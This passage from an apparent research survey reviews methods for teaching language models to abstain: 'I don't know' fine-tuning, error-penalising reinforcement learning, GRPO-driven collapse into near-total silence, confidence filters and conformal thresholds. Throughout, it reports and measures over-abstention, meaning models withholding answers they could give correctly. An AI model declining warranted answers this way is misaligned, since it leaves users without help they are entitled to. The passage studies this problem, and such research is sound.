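The amount of abstention also depends heavily on how developers fine-tune. For TriviaQA, the CRaFT paper trained all of the model's parameters, while the GRAIT paper used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. With the basic recipe and full fine-tuning, Llama 3 got 45% of TriviaQA questions right and 13% wrong. With LoRA, it got 57% right and 28% wrong. On Natural Questions, the fully fine-tuned version declined 57% of questions, and the LoRA version declined none. The survey by Wen and colleagues cites other work in which LoRA reduced over-abstention. LoRA also reduced it in the CRaFT and GRAIT results, but the model also gave many more wrong answers.

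Researchers also disagree about whether learned abstention carries over to new subjects. Zhang, Diao and colleagues call it a "meta-skill", partly because R-Tuning made models refuse most questions about invented concepts or false premises. Wen and colleagues point to a study that found poor transfer between subjects and models. The LoRA result supports that study, since a model that had learned to decline some TriviaQA questions did not decline any from Natural Questions.

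Later work gives little reason to think that the basic method separates the two effects well. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang and colleagues found that R-Tuning had a higher average risk than a good confidence threshold when both answered the same share of questions. Of the several fine-tuned models compared in *Stick to What You Know* (2026), the one that declined most often on ordinary factual tests was also the most reliable at declining unanswerable questions.

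Safety training can add to the over-abstention. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) combined CRaFT with training to refuse harmful requests. When the safety training came first, the models gave substantially fewer correct answers to factual questions. When CRaFT came first, the models kept those correct answers and still learned both kinds of refusal.

Some researchers now use "I don't know" fine-tuning before further training. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it to teach models a standard way to refuse questions about images, then uses preference training to adjust when they refuse. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) follows R-Tuning with reinforcement learning, where the reward for abstaining affects how often the model abstains.

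## Reinforcement learning that penalises wrong answers

Fine-tuning on "I don't know" examples gives a model replies to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A developer can therefore use the reward to penalise wrong answers. The usual reward for teaching models to reason gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it includes no such penalty.

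### Rewarding only correct answers

Rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing, just as binary grading does. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and tested it on four sets of factual questions without search. After training, the share of all questions on which it abstained fell from about 15% to zero, while correct answers rose from 32% to 37% and wrong answers from 53% to 63%.

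*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, mostly of questions with no definite answer. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. The paper reports that reasoning training reduced abstention on such questions by 24% on average. That figure comes from only two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, each compared with a version without reasoning training. Developers made both by fine-tuning on reasoning written by other models, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. More direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, an open model with a saved copy from each stage of training. Its final stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention.

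Letting the models reason for longer raised their accuracy but generally made them abstain even less. They often invented the missing information, sometimes after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models internally register that a problem can't be solved but still fail to abstain.

### Giving abstention its own reward

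A three-valued reward uses the earlier scoring rule in training. It gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, and subtracts the error penalty L for a wrong answer, so the threshold is again L/(1 + L). A model in training only learns which of its replies scored better than others, and doesn't calculate this threshold.

A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several replies to each question and gives each reply an advantage:

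advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, giving both the same reward makes both advantages zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. Giving the abstention 0 and the wrong answer −1 makes their advantages 1 and −1, so the model becomes more likely to abstain. In a group with one abstention and one correct answer, the abstention has the negative advantage, so the model becomes more likely to answer.

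The same reward can therefore encourage abstention on questions the model gets wrong and discourage it on questions it gets right. The reward doesn't require labelling questions as known or unknown in advance. Wei and colleagues also tried adding such labels, marking a question unknown if all 256 answers sampled before training were wrong. This slightly lowered the average net score, which they attribute to the labels staying fixed while the model changed.

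### TruthRL

TruthRL uses an error penalty of 1. The table shows averages over the four question sets, again without search. All the training used CRAG, one of the four sets.

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Rewarded only for correct answers | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
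| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Rewarded only for correct answers | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Compared with the original Llama, TruthRL's error rate was 33 points lower and its rate of correct answers only one point lower. This comparison understates the loss of correct answers, because reinforcement learning can also make a model better at answering. The model rewarded only for correct answers is a better guide to what Llama could have got right. Compared with that model, TruthRL's error rate was 43 points lower and its rate of correct answers 6 points lower. Withholding as many answers at random would have lowered the rate of correct answers by about 18 points. R-Tuning answered nearly the same share of questions as TruthRL but got far fewer right, so TruthRL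 was clearly better at choosing what to withhold.

When TruthRL's Llama gave an answer, it was still wrong about 40% of the time, because a penalty of 1 discourages only answers that are less than 50% likely to be right. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, TruthRL removed most of the errors but also half of the correct answers, which fell from 16% to 8%.

Wei and colleagues conclude that TruthRL makes models abstain only when they lack the knowledge to answer. Their main evidence is that the model abstained on 84.5% of a set of difficult questions that almost no method answered correctly. This doesn't show how often it withheld answers it knew. A test on school mathematics is more reassuring, because the model abstained on only 3% of problems and got 85% right. A model trained with R-Tuning on the same factual questions as TruthRL abstained on 91% of the mathematics problems and got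 2% right.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. With a penalty of 1 for errors and a reward of r for abstaining, the confidence threshold for answering is (1 + r)/2. On CRAG, with retrieved documents in the prompt, raising r from −0.5 to 0 cut errors by 7.5 points and correct answers by about 1 point. Raising it to 0.5 cut errors by another 3.6 points and correct answers by another 6. They prefer r = 0 because it gave the highest net score, but that score also counts an abstention as 0, so it favours the model trained with r = 0.

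### Reinforced Hesitation

*Honesty over Accuracy*, which found that frontier models ignored penalties stated in the prompt, also tested penalties applied during training. Its method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty. On logic puzzles about who is lying, Qwen3-1.7B trained without a penalty got 84% right and about 15% wrong. When trained with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, it got 77.5% right, abstained on 19.5%, and got at most 3% wrong. It abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones.

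The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics and Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions.

| Penalty | Threshold | Mathematics: correct / wrong / unanswered | Medicine: correct / wrong / unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5 / 11.4 / 0.1 | 50.1 / 49.9 / 0.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6 / 6.3 / 6.1 | 31.9 / 21.9 / 46.2 |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8 / 6.1 / 8.2 | 15.9 / 5.2 / 78.9 |
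| 5 | 83% | 81.8 / 5.2 / 13.0 | 6.3 / 0.9 / 92.8 |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9 / 2.8 / 34.4 | almost all unanswered |

In mathematics, the first increase in the penalty removed about six errors for each correct answer lost. The last increase removed only one error for about every eight correct answers lost, which is roughly the rate that Chow's rule predicts between confidence thresholds of 83% and 91%. In medicine, where the model was weaker, even a penalty of 1 removed over a third of the correct answers. Many of those were probably lucky guesses, since each question had only four substantive options.

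The researchers checked whether the cautious models abstained on the right problems by looking at how the model trained without a penalty did on those problems. That model got 88.5% of all the mathematics problems right, but only 34% of those left unanswered at a penalty of 1 and 75% of those left unanswered at a penalty of 10. Since 75% is below the 91% threshold, abstaining on the latter group as a whole was better than letting the penalty-free model answer it.

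The average can hide individual problems that the model should have answered. The model trained without a penalty solved two logic puzzles on 100% and 98% of its attempts, while the model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 72% and 78% of its attempts at them. This looks like over-abstention even by the strict standard, though the researchers chose these puzzles as extreme cases. In one example, the penalised model followed the same reasoning as the other but stopped just before the solution. In 59% of the 44 abstentions the researchers examined, the model cited time or effort. Some abstentions may therefore reflect how long a model keeps working on a problem rather than whether it could have found good grounds for an answer.

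Training one model per penalty worked better than putting the penalty in the prompt during training. A single mathematics model trained with varying stated penalties changed its abstention rate by only 8 points, while the separate models' abstention rates spanned 34 points.

The researchers could recover lost coverage by passing each problem that a model declined to answer to a less cautious model. A chain of four models with penalties of 10, 5, 2 and 1 got 88.5% of the mathematics problems right and 6.9% wrong, using an average of 1.5 attempts per problem. The chain matched the accuracy of the model trained without a penalty and made far fewer errors, but its results were only slightly different from those of the penalty-1 model alone.

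### The same reward can produce very different models

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen 3 4B on MedMCQA, keeping the error penalty at 1 and varying the reward for abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / unanswered | Qwen: correct / wrong / unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
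| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. But Granite's change was far too large to be due to chance. It answered almost every question at a reward of −0.25, about a fifth at 0 and none at 0.3. At 0.3, Qwen's rates of correct answers and errors were each about 17 points lower than those of the original model when it could abstain.

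The results depended on the starting model as well as the reward. On open-ended mathematics, Granite almost never abstained before training. It still didn't abstain after training with a reward of −0.25, because there were too few abstentions to reinforce. It got 66% of the problems right. When Jha and colleagues applied R-Tuning before training with the same reward, Granite abstained on 81% of problems and got 9% right.

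Teaching abstention on random questions had a different weakness, in that it made Granite more cautious but not more selective. Granite then abstained on 21% of the medical questions, but it lost about as many correct answers as wrong ones compared with using the reward alone.

### Why a penalty can silence a model

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how training with a three-valued reward can lead to near-total silence. Let P be the probability that the model answers instead of abstaining. P depends on an internal score v through P = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), so raising v makes an answer more likely. If an answer would be right with probability p, a small increase in v changes the expected reward at the rate

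P(1 − P) × [p − L(1 − p)]

This is the reward gradient, which sets the direction and strength of the training. The bracket is the average score for answering, which is positive when the answer is worth giving. But the factor P(1 − P) in front of it shrinks from 0.25 at P = 0.5 to about 0.001 at P = 0.001, because a model that almost never answers rarely receives the reward that would train it to answer.

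Developers often add a charge for moving away from the original model, called a KL penalty, which should pull a silent model back towards answering. Che and colleagues show that its pull on v is

β × P(1 − P) × (v₀ − v)

where v₀ is the original score and β is the strength of the penalty. The pull contains the same factor, so it fades along with the reward gradient. Complete silence also has only a limited KL cost, and at typical penalty strengths it still scores better than the original model.

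Suppose the error penalty is 4.5, so the threshold is 82%. A model is asked 80 obscure questions, each of which it has a 25% chance of getting right, and 20 familiar ones, each with a 95% chance. Answering scores an average of −3.125 points on each obscure question and 0.725 on each familiar one. If the model could adjust v separately for each question, it would learn to withhold only the obscure answers. But if all the questions share part of v, training lowers that part, because answering all the obscure questions loses 250 points on average and answering all the familiar ones gains only 14.5. The model then withholds the familiar answers too.

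The mean reward improves while this happens. Answering everything earns about −2.36 points per question, silence earns 0, and the best policy, answering only the familiar questions, earns 0.145. Silence therefore achieves 94% of the possible improvement, even though it eliminates every warranted answer. In the theory, the mean reward rises towards zero, with the gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time, so the reward curve looks like steady progress.

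The collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question must lose points on average.
- The questions must share a limited signal that controls whether the model answers.
- Abstention must be an action that the model can choose during training.

In the models that Che and colleagues analyse, removing any one of these prevents the collapse. The silence isn't necessarily permanent, because training can eventually make the shared signal favour the familiar questions, though this can take a very long time.

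Some earlier results fit this account. Granite got 47% of the medical questions right when it had to answer, so at a threshold of 50% answering everything would lose points on average, and its coverage fell sharply. Qwen got 67.5% right, which was above the strictest threshold of 65%, and it kept answering most questions. In the logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easy ones partway through training, before its abstention rate on them fell to 10%. But abstaining can also be correct, and *Honesty over Accuracy* notes that its medical models never reached the 91% accuracy needed to justify answering at a penalty of 10. To identify a collapse, researchers have to check whether a model that abstains could still answer well.

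### How GRPO can erase the penalty

GRPO adds a separate problem when answers become rare. Suppose a model abstains in seven of eight replies to a question and answers in the other. If the answer is right, its reward is 1 and its advantage is 2.65. If it's wrong, its advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which rises with the penalty.

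In such groups, only the sign of the reward matters. The effective penalty is 1 whatever the developer chose, and the threshold moves to 50%. With a nominal penalty of 4.5, training would encourage answers with a 50% to 82% chance of being right, which the rule was meant to discourage. This happens only when the model answers much less than once per group. When it answers more often, the chosen threshold still applies, and training makes the model less likely to answer the same questions. The model's answer rate on these questions therefore settles at a level that depends on the group size instead of the penalty.

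Developers can avoid this by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation. Discarding groups in which every reply got the same reward doesn't help. It saves training steps, but Che and colleagues prove that it doesn't alter the expected change that the reward produces per reply generated.

### Silence on questions a model could still answer

To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The model had to start each response with one of two symbols, one to begin an answer and one to refuse, so the researchers could read P directly. The model had a 15–35% chance of being right on 80% of the training questions and at least a 90% chance on the rest.

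The researchers then measured P on 500 well-known questions kept out of the training. In all three runs, the median P fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps, yet the model's accuracy when forced to answer still averaged 94–97%. At each check, they forced 256 answers per question. For at least 432 of the 500 questions in each run, these answers gave strong evidence that accuracy stayed above the 82% threshold. The training therefore suppressed hundreds of warranted answers, and lucky guesses can't explain the loss.

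A control run kept the same questions but removed the effect of the rewards on the difficult ones. Its median P stayed at 1.000 throughout, so the rewards on the difficult questions had suppressed answers to the easy ones in the main runs. By the end of the main runs, the reward gradient was zero and the pull towards the original model was almost zero.

A single run with Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps. The model answered almost none of the well-known questions for about 6,000 steps, then started answering again before the run ended at step 8,000. Its median P returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so it still withheld about a third of the answers. With only one run, it's unclear how typical this recovery is.

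### How far the theory applies

The main theorem applies to a simplified model in which a small, separate component controls whether the model answers. An extension covers models that generate whole replies, if they use separate parameters for answers and refusals. Ordinary transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, have no such component and use the same parameters for both, so neither result covers them.

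The Qwen experiments show that a transformer can still collapse in this way. But they used two models from one family, short factual questions, and a training mix designed so that answering everything would lose points. Each model also had to choose between two symbols, and nobody has tested the theory on freely written refusals. The analysis also omits common features of real training, such as limits on the size of each update.

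Question mixes on which models lose points overall may be common. Che and colleagues point to the first AA-Omniscience results, in which nearly all the models had negative net scores. If those models abstain whenever their confidence falls below a sharp cut-off, training them on such questions would initially make them abstain more. Che and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a sharp cut-off is the weakest step in their argument.

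TruthRL is the main apparent counterexample. Che and colleagues suggest that answering everything may not have lost points on its training questions, especially those with retrieved documents. They also note that with a penalty of 1, GRPO's effective penalty is the same as the chosen one. The first explanation doesn't seem to fit the runs without search. Llama and Qwen models rewarded only for correct answers got 43% and 35% of CRAG's test questions right, so answering everything should have lost points. The TruthRL versions still answered 55% and 34% of the questions. An ordinary transformer therefore doesn't always stop answering when trained on questions where answering everything loses points, perhaps because it can treat questions more independently than the simplified model can.

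### Training confidence instead of abstention

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training altogether. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. In their experiments, the reward is

2 × correct + 1 − (correct − c)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last part is the Brier score turned into a reward, so it is highest on average when the confidence matches the chance of being right. The model abstains only in use, when a filter withholds answers whose confidence is below the chosen threshold. Because it answers every question in training, it keeps learning which answers are right.

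Without the extra reward for correct answers, a calibrated model that gets a question right 30% of the time would earn 0.79 points on average, but it could earn 1 point by always answering incorrectly and reporting zero confidence. The theory shows that the weight on correctness, here 2, must be greater than 1 to remove this incentive.

On the same training mix, the 1.5B model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% with this reward, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7B model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. The confidence came from a probe of the hidden state, so these runs don't show that a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

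Another proposal, UCPO (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), keeps abstention in training but changes how advantages are calculated from rewards. Che and colleagues describe it as decoupling the advantages linked to uncertainty, in response to a bias that rewards for uncertainty had introduced. In their own analysis, they find that changing either the score or the calculation of advantages could prevent the collapse, so this kind of repair might work.

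Penalizing errors directly can work better than training confidence. On competition mathematics, *Honesty over Accuracy* found that models trained with a penalty for wrong answers scored higher than using a threshold on trained confidence to decide when to answer, at every penalty above zero.

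## Separating the answer from the decision to give it

When a model trained to abstain replies "I don't know", the developer has no answer to show later. If the training has made the model too cautious, the developer has to train it again. The alternative, which Che and colleagues' repair also uses, is to let the model answer every question and use a separate filter to choose which answers to show. The filter shows an answer only if an estimator gives it a confidence score above a threshold.

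Each service that uses the model can then set its own threshold and change it without retraining. Developers can check the withheld answers against a reference to see how many were right. But a filter can't improve an answer, and it can separate fabrications from warranted answers only as well as the scores do.

### Four sources of confidence

The score that takes the least computation uses the probabilities the model gave to the words and word fragments of its answer as it wrote them. Zhang and colleagues average the logarithms of these probabilities over the final answer, leaving out the reasoning before it. The score partly reflects confidence in a wording instead of a fact, because the model divides probability between equivalent wordings such as "30 September" and "September 30th". Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal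 Abstention* that the score also becomes a weaker indicator of correctness as answers get longer.

A model can also assess its own answer. In a method called P(True), researchers give the model a new prompt containing the question and its proposed answer, and ask whether the answer is true. The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

Semantic entropy measures agreement across samples. Zhang and colleagues' version has three steps:

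1. Draw ten more answers to the same question, with some randomness.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, putting two together only if each implies the other.
3. Compute H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

If all ten answers give 30 September, the entropy H is 0. If six give 30 September, three give 1 October and one gives 12 May, H is 0.90. If all ten differ, it is 2.30. Lower entropy counts as higher confidence. Generating the extra answers takes a lot of compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reaches the same performance with 41% fewer answers on average, while *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict the entropy from hidden states. Entropy also measures the spread of all the answers, not the support for the one the filter might show. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore count how many of the extra answers match the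 first one. Neither measure can detect a false answer that the model gives every time.

The fourth source is a probe of the hidden state. Zhang and colleagues train theirs at the last token of the response, using answers already marked right or wrong. The probe adds almost no computation when used, but it needs marked answers for training and must be refitted whenever the model changes.

No source of confidence scores is best for all questions. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on several question sets. On simple questions about facts from Wikidata, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.73 and P(True) had 0.56. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, P(True) reached 0.70 and semantic entropy scored 0.44, worse than chance. A model that has learned a misconception may well repeat it consistently, which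 gives the wrong answer low entropy. A classifier based on how hidden states change between layers did better on both sets, at 0.82 and 0.86, but it had the advantage of being trained on marked answers from the same sets.

### Training a model to state its confidence

A developer can also train the model to report a useful number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method called RLCR. The model reasons, answers, considers what could be wrong with its answer and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

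correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0, as before, and the subtracted part is the Brier score. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model scores highest on average by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the model averages 0.36 by reporting 60% and 0.20 by reporting 100%. The first term grows with p, so the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

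A scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities in this way is called proper, but not every proper rule is safe to combine with a reward for correctness. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right scores −0.31 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The squared rule avoids this because its penalty can't exceed 1. But its average reward, p², is almost flat near zero, which leaves little incentive to improve on a very unlikely answer. Che and colleagues' version gives a stronger incentive because it doubles the weight on correctness.

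Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which come with passages to read, and removed some of the necessary passages from two-thirds of the training examples. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The table compares RLCR with a model rewarded only for correct answers, using three sources of confidence for that model.

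| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy / calibration error / AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy / calibration error / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| Correctness only, token probability | 63.0% / 0.36 / 0.72 | 53.9% / 0.42 / 0.60 |
| Correctness only, second model as classifier | 63.0% / 0.07 / 0.66 | 53.9% / 0.24 / 0.58 |
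| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. It had a smaller effect on discrimination. Token probability ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better, but its values were far too high because the model had usually settled on an answer while reasoning. An AUROC of 0.69 is also slightly below the level at which Yona and colleagues' simulated filter discarded half of the correct answers. With RLCR, a stated confidence of 75% therefore corresponds to roughly 75% accuracy, at least on familiar material, but a filter that applies a threshold to these scores would still withhold many correct answers.

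On the six other sets, the calibration error was still 0.21, and the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, RLCR's AUROC on mathematics was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the separate classifier. A short round of fine-tuning before RLCR raised the AUROC to 0.78 but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 51% to 44%. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and adds the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

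### Answering better or withholding better

TruthRL makes fewer errors than a filter applied to the same original model at the same coverage. This could mean that it has learned to choose better what to withhold. It could also mean that the training has simply taught it to answer more questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues separated the two explanations with an exact formula for the risk at coverage c:

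risk = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

Here r₀ is the share of all questions that the original model gets wrong when it answers everything. A, the answering ability, is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into right ones, divided by the number of questions answered. D, the distinguishing ability, is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it withholds 40 answers, 30 of which would have been wrong, so D is 75%. That leaves 10 errors among 60 answers. If training also corrects 3 of them, A is 5% and the risk is 7 out of 60, or about 12%.

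Zhang and colleagues applied this to nine combinations of model (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B) and dataset (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA). TruthRL's average D was 84.29%. Filtering the original model's answers to the same coverage gave 59.47% with token probability, 74.84% with P(True) and 84.64% with semantic entropy. Withholding answers at random would have given about 55%, so token probability was barely useful, while semantic entropy matched TruthRL. TruthRL's remaining advantage was its A of 5.07%, which came from answering better.

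The formula classifies every abstention by the original model's answer to that question. If training taught the model a fact that it then declined to state, this counts as a good abstention, so a trained model's D may look slightly better than it is.

### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

If TruthRL's advantage comes from answering better, a developer could train the model only to answer correctly and then add a filter. Zhang and colleagues call this "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select" (TAPS). They used reinforcement learning with 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, then fitted the estimator to the trained model. The table shows average risk over the nine combinations, with both filters set to match the coverage of the method in the first column.

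| Abstention training | Its own risk | Filter on original model, semantic entropy | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 23.61% | 22.83% | 20.86% |
| TruthRL, abstaining earns 0.5 | 28.08% | 31.40% | 27.46% | 25.95% |
| TruthRL, abstaining earns 0 | 26.93% | 31.29% | 27.39% | 26.04% |
| TruthRL, abstaining earns −0.5 | 27.33% | 30.97% | 26.97% | 25.88% |
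| UCPO | 31.96% | 24.63% | 25.53% | 22.55% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a filter on a model with no further training, which is strong evidence that they chose poorly which answers to withhold. TruthRL came closer to TAPS with a probe, but TAPS had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons. Across all 27, TAPS's risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. That advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where its risk was about 5 points lower. On the other two models, its risk was 0.3 points higher on average.

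The clearer difference is in control over how often the model answers. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 should raise the confidence needed to answer from 25% to 75%. Yet in eight of the nine combinations, the coverage of the three retrained models differed by less than 5 points. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, coverage rose when it should have fallen, from 38% with a reward of −0.5 to 46% with a reward of 0.5.

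In a further test, Qwen2.5-7B answered almost everything when abstaining earned −1, the same as an error. Coverage dropped abruptly when abstaining earned −0.9, a reward that justifies withholding only answers with less than a 5% chance of being right. Larger rewards changed coverage little. But in Wei and colleagues' own tests with retrieved documents, raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 lowered coverage by about 18 points.

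A developer can also filter TruthRL's answers, but this can only lower its coverage, because the model gave no answer to the questions it declined. On Qwen3-8B, this combination performed about as well as TAPS on TriviaQA and sometimes better on the other two sets when few questions were answered. Training to abstain may therefore still help in systems that answer few questions.

### Accuracy training can weaken the confidence signal

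TAPS treats answering and filtering as separate stages, but the first affects the second. Accuracy training raised the share of correct answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every combination. Its effect on AUROC was mixed, and for Llama, the three scores that need no marked answers often became much worse at ranking. The problem can be hidden at high coverage and serious at low coverage, as it was for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions:

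| Questions answered | Risk with semantic entropy, before → after accuracy training | Risk with a probe, before → after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 46.8% → 44.0% | 48.0% → 39.3% |
| 15% | 19.8% → 36.9% | 28.2% → 23.8% |

Before the training, a developer using semantic entropy could more than halve the risk by having the model answer fewer questions. Afterwards, the same change lowered the risk by only 7 points, so the threshold gave little control. This is probably because a reward for correct answers favours giving the same best guess every time, whether or not the model has good grounds for it. More questions then get ten matching answers and an entropy of zero, and the filter can only choose among those at random.

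Refitting the probe to the trained model largely avoided this, which suggests the hidden state still contained information about correctness that agreement no longer revealed. But Zhang and colleagues trained and tested each probe on questions from the same set, so the results don't show that a probe would protect warranted answers on subjects it wasn't trained on.

Accuracy training still lowered the risk in 81 of 90 comparisons at matched coverage, by 3.6 points on average.

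### Correct answers that a good filter withholds

A filter can match TruthRL's ability to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones and still withhold some correct answers. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that a semantic entropy filter set to TruthRL's coverage withheld 3% of the original Llama's correct answers on TriviaQA, where it let through 90% of all answers. On PopQA, where it let through only 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers, it withheld 36% of the correct ones. TruthRL itself withheld slightly more, 4% and 39%. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, but moving the decision outside the model didn't remove the trade-off.

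However, the loss is easier to reverse. A developer who finds a 36% loss unacceptable can lower the threshold and immediately show more of those answers, but also more errors.

All of this evidence comes from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters giving short answers, such as a name or date, from memory. Zhang and colleagues leave larger models, search and longer tasks for future work. A larger model might have better confidence signals, or it might make errors that are harder to tell apart from what it knows. Grading is a smaller source of uncertainty. The grader matched human judges on 91% of 300 outputs, and 25 of its 27 mistakes marked a correct answer wrong, so the true risks are probably somewhat lower than reported.

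### What a conformal guarantee covers

A developer still has to choose the threshold. Conformal abstention sets it from a calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers, in a way that limits future errors. In Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' method, the developer picks a limit α and uses the lowest threshold at which

(wrong answers shown + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration questions. With 100 questions and a limit of 10%, the filter may show at most nine wrong answers. With a limit of 5% and fewer than 19 questions, even zero errors isn't enough, so the system abstains on everything.

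The guarantee is that the chance of the system answering a new question wrongly is at most α. It doesn't require well-calibrated scores, but it is narrower than it sounds in several ways:

- It limits errors as a share of all questions, not of the answers shown. If the limit is 10% and the system answers 40% of questions, a quarter of its answers could be wrong.
- It holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set could give a threshold that is too low. The paper also gives stricter versions that hold for most sets.
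- It assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions, as if someone had shuffled them all together.
- It sets no limit on abstention, and a system that never answers satisfies it perfectly.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested Gemini Pro, a 2023 model, on TriviaQA with a 10% error limit and 800 calibration questions. Using token probability, the system abstained on 54% of questions and answered 6% wrongly, so about 14% of the answers it gave were wrong. When they used the number of matching answers as the score, the system abstained on every question, which met the guarantee but withheld every warranted answer. Even the strictest threshold that allowed any answers, which required all ten extra answers to match, would have let through too many errors.

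Xu and colleagues argue that users care more about how often the answers they receive are right. Their method fixes the coverage and gives a lower bound on that share, based on the relation

share of shown answers that are right = share of correct answers kept × overall accuracy / coverage

If a model is right on 50% of questions and the filter shows 40% of its answers while keeping 64% of the correct ones, 80% of the shown answers are right. At a fixed coverage (the share of answers shown), the only way to make the shown answers more reliable without improving the model is to keep more of its correct answers. The developer chooses the coverage and has to accept the resulting reliability. *COIN* (2025) instead starts with a limit on the error rate among shown answers and looks for the threshold that shows as many acceptable answers as possible within that limit.

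A guarantee that limits errors doesn't measure how much warranted assertion the filter suppresses, so the share of correct answers kept has to be measured separately. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) reports this share as "power". The error rate and the power can both change when users ask different kinds of questions from those in the calibration set. For this reason, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) claims no formal guarantee, although it also tunes its thresholds on held-out questions. Even when the questions match, the guarantee limits only the average error rate, so a system could meet it while making most of its errors on one obscure subject.

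## Hedged answers and how readers respond to them

A filter either shows an answer or withholds it, even when the model has grounds for only a hedged answer. Yona and colleagues want developers to use hedging as a third option. They count an error as a hallucination only if the model states it without a hedge, so by their definition a model can stop hallucinating without withholding any answers.

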